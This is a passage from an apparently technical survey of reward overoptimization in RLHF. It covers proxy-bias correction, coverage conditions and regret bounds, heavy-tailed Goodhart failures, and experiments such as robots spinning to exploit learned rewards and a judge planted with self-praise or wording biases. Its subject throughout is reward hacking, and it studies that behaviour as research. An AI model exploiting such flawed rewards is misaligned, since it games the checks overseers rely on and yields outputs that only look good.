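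This argument fails if the labeled responses come from the base policy and the unlabeled ones from the optimized policy. At λ = 1, the estimate is the judge's average on the unlabeled responses minus its average error on the labeled ones. In the 3% example, the estimate is 0.63 − 0.06 = 0.57, while the average true reward is −0.63.

During training, the same formula combines gradients, the directions in which to adjust the model's weights, instead of average scores. Frankel and colleagues use a more general version:

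$$\hat g = (1-a-b)\,g_n^f + a\,g_n + b\,g_N^f,$$

where g_n is the gradient from the true labels, g_n^f the gradient from the judge's scores on the same n responses, and g_N^f the gradient from the judge's scores on the other N. If B is the judge's gradient bias, the bias of this estimate is (1 − a)B. Prediction-powered and doubly robust methods set a = 1 and so have no bias, provided that everything comes from one distribution. If the labels come from an old policy, where the judge's bias was B_old, and the other responses from a new one, where it is B_new, then with b = 1 the bias is B_new − aB_old. Full weight on the true labels removes only as much bias as the judge had on the old policy's responses.

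Frankel and colleagues set a below 1 on purpose, because unbiased estimates can be very noisy. They show that the expected squared error is

$$(1-a)^2B^2+\frac{(1-a-b)^2\sigma_f^2+a^2\sigma^2+2a(1-a-b)C}{n}+\frac{b^2\sigma_f^2}{N}.$$

Here σ² and σ_f² are the variances of single-example gradients under true labels and under the judge, and C is their covariance. When a = 1, even unlimited judge scores can't reduce the error below S/n, where S = σ² − C²/σ_f², so they can't make up for a shortage of true labels. The best value of a is about B²/(B² + S/n), so the method relies more on the judge when its bias looks small relative to the noise in the labels.

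The same formulas apply to estimating an average. Suppose, in the 3% example, that expert labels vary around the true reward with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 50 labels, the best unbiased estimate has a standard error of 0.07, which is larger than the judge's average error of 0.06, so the formula puts 42% of the weight on the true labels. On the optimized policy's responses, where the judge's average error is 1.26, the true labels should get over 99% of the weight. The method tunes the weight during training, but it estimates the bias from the labeled examples. If those all came from the base policy, the estimate would not reflect the larger error.

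The same-distribution assumption is easy to satisfy when a developer fits a reward model to a fixed set of response pairs, because experts can label a random subset of them. The correction then brings the reward model close to what full expert labeling would have produced. But the model is still fitted to that set of pairs, and it could have the wrong form for responses unlike them.

### Zero measured reliance on length

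Suppose a developer removes a reward model's bias toward length and confirms on labeled data that the bias is gone. Lamparth and colleagues find that this confirms very little about the optimized policy.

They define a proxy's *linear reliance* on a set of features by approximating its scores as a weighted sum of the features, with the smallest average squared error over some distribution of responses. The weights are

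$$g=\left(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\right)^{-1}\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r],$$

where Φ is the list of features and r is the proxy. To remove the length bias, the developer subtracts the length weight times the length from every score. On the same distribution, the new proxy's reliance on length is then zero by construction, and its reliance on the other features is unchanged.

But the formula averages over a particular distribution, so the measured reliance depends on that distribution as well as on the proxy. In one simulation, the proxy included both length and length squared. Its measured reliance on length was 1.0 when the labeled responses had the base policy's average length, and −1.4 when they averaged 1.5 standard deviations shorter. The first measurement led to a length penalty, and training with it lowered the true reward by 0.10. The second led to a length bonus, which raised the true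 reward by 0.14.

If the proxy is a weighted sum of the features, its weights are the same on every distribution. Optimization can still lengthen answers after the length weight is removed if the proxy rewards something correlated with length, such as confidence. Optimizing for quality alone lengthened answers in the same way in the earlier Gaussian example.

Differences between prompts can also distort the measurement. If difficult questions get both longer answers and higher scores, the proxy will appear to rely on length even if length doesn't raise scores among answers to the same question. Optimization compares only these answers, so Lamparth and colleagues also define a version of the measurement that first subtracts each prompt's averages.

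### What scores on labeled responses can establish

Lamparth and colleagues sort the results of removing a bias by what happens to the optimized policy. In a *success*, the true reward rises and no other spurious feature changes. In a *contaminated success*, the true reward rises but another spurious feature changes. In *substitution*, another spurious feature changes and the true reward doesn't rise. In *overcorrection*, the true reward falls and no other spurious feature changes.

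They prove that no score computed on the label distribution can always tell these apart, even if it uses the true reward of every labeled response. The proof constructs four cases with the same proxy, true reward, correction and labels. Call the three features length, confidence and quality. The proxy is their sum, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction removes length. The features are independent among the labeled responses but have different correlations in the four base policies. At β = 1, with all features in standard deviations, removing length has these effects:

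| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every score on the labels is the same in all four cases, because nothing that goes into it differs. The cases differ only in which other features the old length reward was bringing along. ("Substitution" is a slightly odd name for the third row, where confidence falls. With a correlation of −0.5 it would rise by the same amount.)

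The theorem requires the label distribution to differ from the base policy's, as it usually does in public benchmarks of reward models, which score a fixed set of responses from various sources. The theorem does not apply directly to the three-step protocol, where developers label the base policy's own responses. They could in principle reweight those responses by e^(βr) to predict what each optimized policy would do. But Lamparth and colleagues note that this is unreliable when the optimized policy concentrates on responses the base policy rarely produces. In the 3% example, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the one or two bad responses among the fifty labeled.

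Many benchmarks only check which of two responses a proxy scores higher, so even a perfect ranking of the labeled responses doesn't reveal whether the scale of the scores has changed. Removing a feature often changes that scale, so the same nominal β can produce stronger or weaker optimization than before.

A second theorem shows that the outcome can be identified if the evaluation also includes responses from the policy optimized against the original proxy and from the policy optimized against the corrected one. The averages of the true reward and of the other spurious features on these two sets of responses are then enough. The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact tilt, that rewards and features are bounded, that no feature is redundant, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. It also requires the true reward on the new responses and a list of the spurious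 features.

The proof is short because these averages define the outcomes. In practice, the theorem means that developers have to collect true labels after optimizing. The result covers only the listed features, so a policy that moved toward some other spurious feature could still count as a success if the true reward rose.

### When a correction survives

A correction holds for any policy if it has the right form, includes every feature that affects the judge's error, and is fitted on enough labels. It can still be off by the same amount for every answer to a prompt, because that error cancels in the tilt.

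The number of labels can be the hardest of these requirements to meet. In the length example, suppose the developer correctly chooses a quadratic curve and individual labels vary by 2 points around the true reward. Fifty base-policy labels would then predict the quality of a 600-word answer with a standard error of about 13 points, and reducing that to 1 point would take about 8,200 labels. Four labels on 600-word answers would also reduce it to 1 point, because the developer would no longer be extrapolating from much shorter answers.

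A calibration based on a summary of the response is valid under every policy if, on average, the true reward depends on the response only through that summary. Even without that condition, the calibration stays valid if training only selects among answers the model already gives and the optimized reward depends only on the summary, because the mix of answers at each summary value then stays the same, as it did for length. A developer who replaces each judge score with the average true reward at that score and then optimizes the result would therefore keep an accurate calibration at any β. The calibration could fail in practice if training teaches the model new ways to earn a high score.

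*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a case in which calibration did survive training. The reward was a judge's probability that an answer was correct, and the policy was a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers checked the probabilities against an answer key on all 25,600 responses from each training run, none of which they had used for calibration. The average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency of correct answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and although the answers became longer, the added length did not increase their reward.

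This is good evidence that a correction can carry over to a changing policy. However, the task was favorable because each answer was either right or wrong. The conventional judge mostly undervalued correct answers, so the policy may have had little to exploit under either reward.

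## Which coverage conditions guarantee a good optimized policy

Theorists measure the damage from a faulty proxy as *regret*, the shortfall relative to the policy that the same training would have produced with the true reward. Let h be the true reward, r the corrected proxy, and π_h and π_r the exponential tilts of the base policy π₀ toward each. Training with the true reward would maximize

$$J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[h]-\tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

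and the regret is J(π_h) − J(π_r). It counts both lost quality and the extra KL penalty that the policy paid to get there.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that for any label distribution ρ that includes every response the base policy can give,

$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_r)\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{2}\;\cdot\;\sup_{0\le t\le 1}\,\max_y\frac{\pi_{r_t}(y)}{\rho(y)}\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(h-r),\qquad r_t=(1-t)\,r+t\,h.$$

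The last factor is the variance of the error that remains on the labeled responses after correction, so a constant offset adds nothing to it. As t goes from 0 to 1, the reward r_t changes gradually from the proxy to the truth, and its tilt moves from the proxy-optimal policy to the truth-optimal one. The middle factor, called the coverage factor, is the largest density ratio between any policy on this path and the label distribution.

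The proof starts from the fact that the regret equals KL(π_r ‖ π_h)/β. Let A(t) be the logarithm of the normalizing constant Z for the reward r_t. Its second derivative is β² times the variance of h − r under the policy at t, and a Taylor expansion of A then gives an exact formula:

$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_r)=\beta\int_0^1(1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{r_t}}(h-r)\,dt.$$

So the regret is a weighted average of the proxy's error variance along the path. Labels from a different distribution don't measure those variances, but each is at most the error variance on the labeled distribution times the largest density ratio. The bound follows because the weight 1 − t integrates to 1/2.

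The running example, in which 3% of the base policy's responses are bad (true reward −1) and the judge scores them +1, shows how the bound behaves. Suppose that β is 4, that the labels come from the base policy, and that a correction lowers the score of the bad responses by varying amounts:

| Score of bad responses | Coverage factor | Remaining variance | Bound | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
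| +1 (no correction) | 20.9 | 0.116 | 4.87 | 1.01 |
| +0.5 | 6.2 | 0.065 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 1.03 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.023 |
| −1 (the truth) | 1.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bound is three to five times too high here, because it applies the path's worst ratio to the whole path. It can be much looser. In a simulation by Dandapanthula and colleagues, where 1% of the base policy's responses are bad and the judge scores them 6, the regret at β = 2 is about 3.3 and the bound is about 48.

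In that simulation, which has four bad responses, a correction that fixes only one of them raises the regret from about 3.29 to 3.44 if all four are equally likely. The policy concentrates on the other three, which incurs a larger KL penalty.

### A condition that depends on the correction

The coverage factor in the table falls from 21 to 1, even though the label distribution never changes, because the correction changes which policy the labels have to cover. This makes the condition circular for a developer deciding what to label. The labels must cover π_r, which depends on the correction and therefore on the labels themselves. They must also cover π_h, which depends on the true reward that the labels are supposed to reveal.

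One approach is to assume a set of rewards that contains both h and r, and to require coverage of every policy that optimizing any reward in the set would produce. If the set is convex, it contains the whole path between h and r, and the bound holds with the worst-case factor. Dandapanthula and colleagues use the set of rewards near the original judge, but acknowledge that a developer typically can't verify that it contains both. This approach yields a label distribution with the smallest possible worst-case factor, which they call the envelope.

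A larger set makes this assumption easier to satisfy but requires more coverage. Suppose the set allows the judge's errors on any two responses to differ by up to S. If the labels come from the judge-optimized policy, the worst-case factor can be as high as e^(βS). In the running example, S must be at least 2 for the set to include the truth. With S = 2 and β = 4, the limit is e^8 ≈ 2,981.

Neither labeling responses from the base policy nor labeling responses from the judge-optimized policy guarantees a good optimized policy in general. Base-policy labels fail when the judge overrates rare responses. Labels on the judge-optimized policy's responses easily cover those cases, but they fail when the judge underrates typical responses, because that policy no longer produces them.

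A developer might instead move in steps toward the policy that is optimal under the true reward. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that under KL regularization, a policy with lower regret covers that optimal policy better. Each improved policy therefore produces better samples to label for the next correction, though every step needs a new batch of labels.

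Bounded rewards rule out infinite density ratios, so coverage by the base policy is always finite, but this is a very weak guarantee because the bound can still be large. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) uses the fact that if every reward is between −B and B, tilting changes a response's probability by a factor of at most e^(2βB). For B = 1 and β = 4, that limit is again 2,981.

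### Covering every policy, or only the best one

The strongest condition in the literature is *global coverage*, which limits the density ratio to at most C for every possible policy. Because a policy may put all its probability on one response, the label distribution must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C. If each token of a 100-token response has probability 1/2, C must exceed 10³⁰, so language models cannot realistically satisfy the condition taken literally.

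Theorists therefore usually restrict the set of policies. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) assumes one limit for all candidate policies, and argues that this is natural because the training only refines a strong starting model. This is reasonable for light training, but heavy optimization against a flawed proxy may move the policy too far from the base policy for the assumption to hold.

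Feature coverage is easier to satisfy than coverage of individual responses. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, labels on some responses also help predict the reward of others. The predictions are more accurate when the labels determine the weights more precisely. In the earlier example, quality is a quadratic function of length and the base policy's answers average 200 words. The standard error of a quality prediction is the label noise divided by the square root of the number of labels, times a coefficient that is 1.2 for a 200-word answer, 11 for a 400-word answer (the ideal length) and 45 for a 600-word answer. Strict versions of feature coverage also often fail in practice, according to *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026).

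A cautious training method needs only *single-policy coverage*, a much weaker condition in which the labels cover one good policy, normally the best one. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of past data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) with proving that a finite limit on that policy's density ratio is both necessary and sufficient. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the ratio, and if the ratio is infinite, no algorithm is guaranteed to beat the policy that produced the data.

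*Pessimistic* methods optimize a lower confidence bound on the reward instead of the best estimate. Responses unlike the labeled ones have wide confidence intervals and so get low scores. With pessimism, it is enough for the labels to cover the best policy well, because its lower bound is then close to its true value. The method chooses a policy whose lower bound is at least as high, and with high probability that policy's true value is above its lower bound. The chosen policy therefore can't be much worse than the best one, even if the labels cover it poorly.

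Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove this for reward models trained on human preferences. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and their regret has no KL term. With n comparisons, the regret of the pessimistic method is at most a constant times √(d/n) times a coefficient for the best policy, apart from a term for the confidence level. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. In the length example, the relevant coefficient for a pessimistic method would be the 11 for the ideal 400-word answer. A method without pessimism might end up at 600 words, where the labels give much less information.

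### Low error on the labels, high regret

Without pessimism, a proxy can be accurate on the labeled responses and still produce a bad policy. Fluri and others (2025) showed that a learned reward function's low error on its training data does not ensure low regret. Zhu and colleagues give an example with only four possible responses. The policy that picks the highest-scoring response under the usual fitted reward model has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n > 1, while the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

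For bounded rewards, the guarantee depends on whether β or the error is fixed first. If β is fixed first, a small enough error guarantees low regret, because the density ratio can't exceed e^(2βB). But the required error can be very small. With B = 1 and β = 4, keeping worst-case regret under 0.1 requires an error variance below about 0.00002 on base-policy labels. If the error is fixed first, a large enough β can still produce high regret. Suppose one in 10,000 base responses is bad, and the judge again scores bad responses +1 when they deserve −1. Its mean squared error on base-policy responses is 0.0004, but at β = 10 the optimized policy gives bad responses 69% of the time.

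In this example, the base policy covers the truth-optimal policy almost perfectly, since the two differ only in one response in 10,000. Single-policy coverage is therefore not enough for ordinary KL-regularized training at a given level of error. Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the KL penalty can replace pessimism. Zhu and colleagues say their analysis gives a reason for penalties that keep the policy near the original one. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty is too weak, because a policy with a small KL divergence can still have an exponentially large density ratio on some responses. They leave a proof to future work, but the example supports them, at least for strong optimization.

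Song and colleagues note that the existing provable method for explicit pessimism is computationally intractable at the scale of language models. Pessimism also protects only against uncertainty from having few labels. Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward has the form of their model, so their analysis does not cover a judge that is wrong without being uncertain, such as one whose rubric rewards invented vital signs.

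### Average coverage

All these conditions use the largest density ratio, so a single extreme response can ruin them. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use an average instead. Their coefficient is the root mean square of the density ratio over the label distribution,

$$\mathcal{C}=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi_r}{\rho}\right)^{2}\right]}=\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi_r\,\|\,\rho)},$$

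where χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The gap between the average proxy reward and the average true reward under the optimized policy is at most 𝒞 times the proxy's root mean squared error on the labels. The proof is one application of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

This bound is nearly tight in the running example. The coefficient is 3.65 and the root mean squared error is 0.346, so the gap is at most 1.263, and the actual gap is 1.256.

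Tang and colleagues also split the coefficient into two factors, one for prompts and one for responses. If medical questions make up 5% of the labeled prompts but 20% of the prompts in use, the prompt factor is 1.21. Overall coverage can therefore be poor even when the labels cover the policy's responses to each prompt well.

The conditions make very different demands on the same base-policy labels. For the running example at β = 4, treating the good responses as one response and the bad ones as another, the coefficients are:

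| Condition | Policies the labels must cover | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | Every possible policy | 33 |
| Path coverage | All policies from proxy-optimal to truth-optimal | 21 |
| Chi-squared coverage | The proxy-optimal policy, on average | 3.6 |
| Single-policy coverage | The truth-optimal policy | 1.03 |

These numbers appear in different bounds, so 3.6 is not simply six times better than 21. But base-policy labels can look sufficient because, as the last row shows, they do represent the policy the developer wants.

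### Why direct preference optimization needs more coverage

Many developers skip the reward model and use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy itself on a fixed set of labeled pairs. By the tilt formula, log(π/π₀)/β equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt, so DPO treats this quantity as an implied reward and adjusts the policy until that reward predicts which response people preferred. With perfect data, DPO gives the same policy as fitting a reward model and then training against it, but Song and colleagues prove that the two policies can differ when coverage is incomplete.

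Their construction has three possible responses, and the base policy gives only the first two. Suppose the implied rewards of these two are each too low by 0.1, a mean squared error of only 0.01. At β = 4, the policy then gives each of them e^(−0.4), or 67%, of the probability it should have. The other 33% goes to the third response, which nobody has labeled. Since the base policy never gives that response, the KL divergence is infinite.

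The problem doesn't show up in the training loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the implied rewards of the two labeled responses, and this difference is exactly right. A policy that gave the third response 99% of the time could have the same loss.

Training with a reward model and fresh samples avoids this for two reasons. Developers normally clip or normalize the reward model's scores, which limits the reward for the third response. The training algorithm also keeps sampling from the current policy, so the KL penalty increases if the policy starts to give the third response. If scores stay between −R and R, the optimized policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed 2Rβ. The labels only need to cover policies within that distance, which Song and colleagues call *local* coverage. The regret is at most a constant times the local coverage coefficient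 times the root mean squared error on the labels.

The guarantee is better, but it can still be weak because the local coefficient can be exponentially large. With R = 1 and β = 4, the labels would have to cover every policy within a KL divergence of 8.

Song and colleagues tested the idea by adding to DPO a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabeled samples. On a summarization task, the KL divergence of a 2.8-billion-parameter model fell from 69 to 49, and its GPT-4-judged win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. This is decent evidence that fresh samples help even without new labels. The method still did worse than PPO with a reward model, so the penalty doesn't account for the whole difference between DPO and PPO.

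### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Limiting the KL divergence from the base policy can fail to limit the damage at all when proxy errors are *heavy-tailed*, which means that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for any such distribution with a finite average, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. If the true reward isn't heavy-tailed, its average under that policy is about the same as before training.

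The construction moves a small amount of probability to responses with very large errors. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ under the base policy, so one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises the average error by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15 from the base policy. A policy that gives responses with errors above a million once in 100,000 times raises the average error by the same amount, at a KL divergence of 0.0003. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 15 would take a KL divergence of at least 112.

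Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in real reward models. They scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked approximately normal. Scores for random token sequences were less clear. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, but a policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward at a KL divergence of about 13. This is reassuring, but they tested only two reward models and could search only a tiny fraction of possible token sequences.

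The paper shows that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then average true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The tilting factor e^(β(h + error)) splits into e^(βh) and e^(β·error), and when the error is independent of h, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of h. True reward therefore rises just as it would without the error, although the KL penalty is larger.

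This guarantee depends mainly on the proxy's errors being independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say that real errors seem to violate that condition. They give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution and the error averages zero at every level of quality. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Optimization favors responses with large positive errors, so it concentrates on that band. At β = 4, average quality is 0.72, compared with 4 for a proxy without errors, and no amount of optimization pressure raises it past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0 when one simply selects responses above a high score, but the limit is 1 in that case too.) If the band runs from −3 to −1 instead, optimizing at β = 4 lowers average quality from 0 to −1.19.

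This dependence is their preferred explanation for overoptimization in experiments where the reward models seem to have light tails. Clipping a proxy's scores rules out the heavy-tailed failure but not this one. In the running example, the judge's error never exceeds 2, so the heavy-tailed failure cannot occur there.

The chi-squared divergence does detect the heavy-tailed policies. In the example, it rises from about 100,000 for errors above 1,000 to about 100 million for errors above a million, even though the KL divergence shrinks. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behavior, and they prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward when training penalizes the chi-squared divergence. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the post that preceded the paper by Kwa and colleagues, now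 has a note citing this result as one that works where KL divergence doesn't.

A bound of this kind takes only a few lines to derive. Let c be the correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The true reward is then c times the proxy plus a remainder with variance 1 − c². By Cauchy–Schwarz, the policy can lower the average remainder by at most √((1 − c²)χ²), so

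$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\; c\cdot\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}.$$

The guarantee quickly stops being useful as optimization increases. For the earlier judge that scores quality plus half of length, which has a correlation of 0.945 with quality, the right-hand side becomes negative at a KL divergence of about 1.7, even though quality in that Gaussian example keeps rising however strongly the policy is optimized. A correlation measured on base-policy responses is little help in predicting the effect of heavy optimization unless we know more about the errors.

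### Coverage lost during training

The results so far mostly assume that training reaches its optimum. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies how training gets there, assuming that the reward is correct. It measures coverage as the average number of samples a policy needs to produce an optimal response, so a policy that responds optimally one time in six has a value of 6.

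REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm behind PPO, provably can start from a base policy with a value of at most 6 and pass through policies whose value is exponentially larger. To end up within ε of the best reward, it may first reach a value on the order of e^(1/√ε), up to constants in the exponent, and then need at least a proportional number of steps to recover. Average reward rises throughout the first phase, so the training curve looks normal. The result holds with exact gradients and without shared weights, so neither noise nor interference between prompts causes it.

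The cause is that policy gradient reinforces rare responses slowly, and here the best response is rare. Suppose a policy gives the best response (reward 1) 1% of the time, a good one (reward 0.9) 59% of the time, and a bad one (reward 0) 40% of the time. Training mostly moves probability from the bad response to the good one. By the time the bad response is down to 1%, average reward has risen from 0.54 to 0.89, but the share of the best response has fallen to about 0.2%. The gradient for the best response is proportional to its share, so progress almost stops. An exact tilt would avoid this because it always raises the share of the highest-scoring response.

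A KL penalty toward the base policy doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty must be weak to allow near-optimal reward, and a weak penalty has a noticeable effect only once coverage is already exponentially bad.

A developer can get a good policy by replacing the base policy in the KL penalty with the current policy after each round of training. The penalty can then be strong enough to keep each round easy, while the small improvements accumulate. If every round comes close enough to its own optimum, the shortfall from the best reward after T rounds with pressure η is at most log(2C)/(ηT), where C is the base policy's value. For C = 6 and η = 1, 25 rounds are enough to bring it below 0.1. On most prompts, every policy along the way also gives optimal responses at least half as often as the base policy did.

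With a biased proxy, however, the "optimal" responses are the ones the proxy scores highest. Resets also remove the limit on total pressure, because T exact rounds at pressure η equal a single tilt at β = ηT. In the running example, four rounds at β = 1 leave 63% of responses bad, the same as a single run at β = 4.

Resets would work well with new labels, though. If rewards stay between −1 and 1, one round at β = 1 changes any response's probability by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, so labels on the current policy's responses cover the next policy fairly well. Labels collected from a policy while its coverage is collapsing would be much less useful, because they would include almost none of the best responses.

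### Why coverage is neither sufficient nor always necessary

Good coverage doesn't help if the correction can't represent the true reward. In the length example, quality peaks at 400 words and the developer fits a straight line. Suppose the labels are spread evenly over answers from 100 to 700 words, which covers almost every sensible length. By symmetry the best line is flat, so the corrected proxy gives every length the same score, and optimization leaves the average answer at 200 words. The line fitted to base-policy labels, with far worse coverage, reached the ideal length at β = 2. This is consistent with the regret bound, because the remaining variance on the well-covered labels is large and more labels won't reduce it.

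Coverage can also be unnecessary, because some errors do no harm. Suppose the judge in the running example scores the bad responses −10 instead of −1. This error is far larger than scoring them +1, and the bound is almost the same for both, at 4.86 for −10 and 4.87 for +1. But the regret is only 0.0001 for −10, compared with 1.01 for +1, because a judge that scores the bad responses −10 still ranks the responses correctly, so optimization removes the bad ones.

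Part of the slack comes from considering the proxy's errors on each policy separately. Regret compares two policies, so errors cancel out on responses that both policies give equally often. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore defines a relative coefficient that measures coverage of the difference between the chosen policy and its plausible competitors. It then proves a regret bound that depends on this coefficient.

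Rashidinejad and colleagues show that single-policy coverage is necessary for a guarantee, because without it some true reward consistent with the labels would make the policy bad. This doesn't contradict the example of the judge that scores −10, since the actual reward may not be one of those. Whether it is depends on the judge's errors, and without labels on the responses in question, the developer can't tell whether the judge scores them ten times too harshly or scores them highly.

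## Experiments with a known true reward

In ordinary training, developers have no true scores for the responses a policy is moving toward. Researchers get around this by treating the score from a scorer they can run on every response as the true reward. The scorer can be a large reward model, a formula, a judge with no added bias, or a program that computes the right answer. The policy trains only on the proxy, but the researchers score the same responses with both, so they can see at which training step the two scores diverge. In experiments where they also choose the proxy's flaw, they can trace the damage to that flaw.

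### The overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the usual design for these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "gold" reward and stood in for human raters, always labeling the response it scored higher as the preferred one. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy with best-of-N or PPO.

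They measured movement by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and fitted a curve to the gold reward for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The gold reward starts at 0, and a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to 0 at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so if the peak came at N = 100, choosing among about five million samples would be no better than taking one at random. The reinforcement learning curve returns to 0 at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The proxy reward kept rising throughout, roughly in proportion to d.

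The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right when the policy has moved very little, because its slope becomes infinite as the movement approaches zero.

In the earlier Gaussian example, the gain in quality is √2 times d times the correlation between the score and quality, so it grows linearly with d and never turns down. The a term contributes the same kind of linear gain here. Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mainly to the extremal type of Goodhart's law, in which responses leave the range the proxy learned from. They found that b shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger, which fits this explanation, but they didn't test the explanation directly.

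With fewer than about 2,000 labeled comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Above that number, more labels gave a higher gold reward and less overoptimization. Training on four times as many labels helped substantially, but making four passes over the same labels was no better than making one.

The larger of two policies, with 6 billion parameters against 1.2 billion, gained less from optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same proxy reward, so a given KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in both. (A KL penalty acted like stopping early.)

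If a developer divides a run of total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new proxy on fresh labels before each, the fitted curve also predicts a final gold reward b·d·log k higher than a single run with one proxy. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which the researchers did not test.

Later experiments found that DPO and related methods also lose quality at high KL divergence, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons to fit a law relating the number of labels to how far a policy can usefully move. Their fit is smooth from 600 comparisons upward, so the threshold near 2,000 may have been specific to the models of 2022.

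### Accurate rewards and failing robots

Two proxies with the same error on held-out labels are not always equally robust to optimization, although Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that they are about equally robust. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, where the true reward is a known formula. They trained a reward model for each task on 52,326 comparisons of robot movements, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

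| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on new pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards were higher for the failing robots than for the successful ones, so the training algorithm had optimized the rewards successfully and the failures came from errors in the rewards.

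The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Fast joints were correlated with slightly higher true reward in the training data, so the learned reward increased slightly with joint speed, and spinning made it much higher. Joint angles and speeds are *distractor features*, inputs that don't affect the true reward. The robot's performance fell almost linearly as the researchers left more of them in.

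Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot. Nearly all the training movements approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head. The true reward does depend on the spoon's position, but the learned reward had the wrong form for that relationship, as did the straight line fitted to answer length.

Tien and colleagues also compared learned rewards with the true reward. On the training movements, rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect preferences. On the movements the optimized robots produced, they were further from it, so a developer who checked only the training movements would have chosen the worse reward.

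### A judge with a planted bias

Wang and colleagues applied the same design to judges in a training environment called CHERRL, where the reward is the sum of two judges' scores. A clean judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, and a second judge adds 0.5 if it detects a chosen feature. The clean score serves as the true reward.

The researchers planted four biases, one at a time, by adding a bonus for particular words (such as "empower"), a rigid format, a warm tone, or self-praise (such as a closing remark about how well the answer meets the user's needs). They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, for a total of eight runs. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

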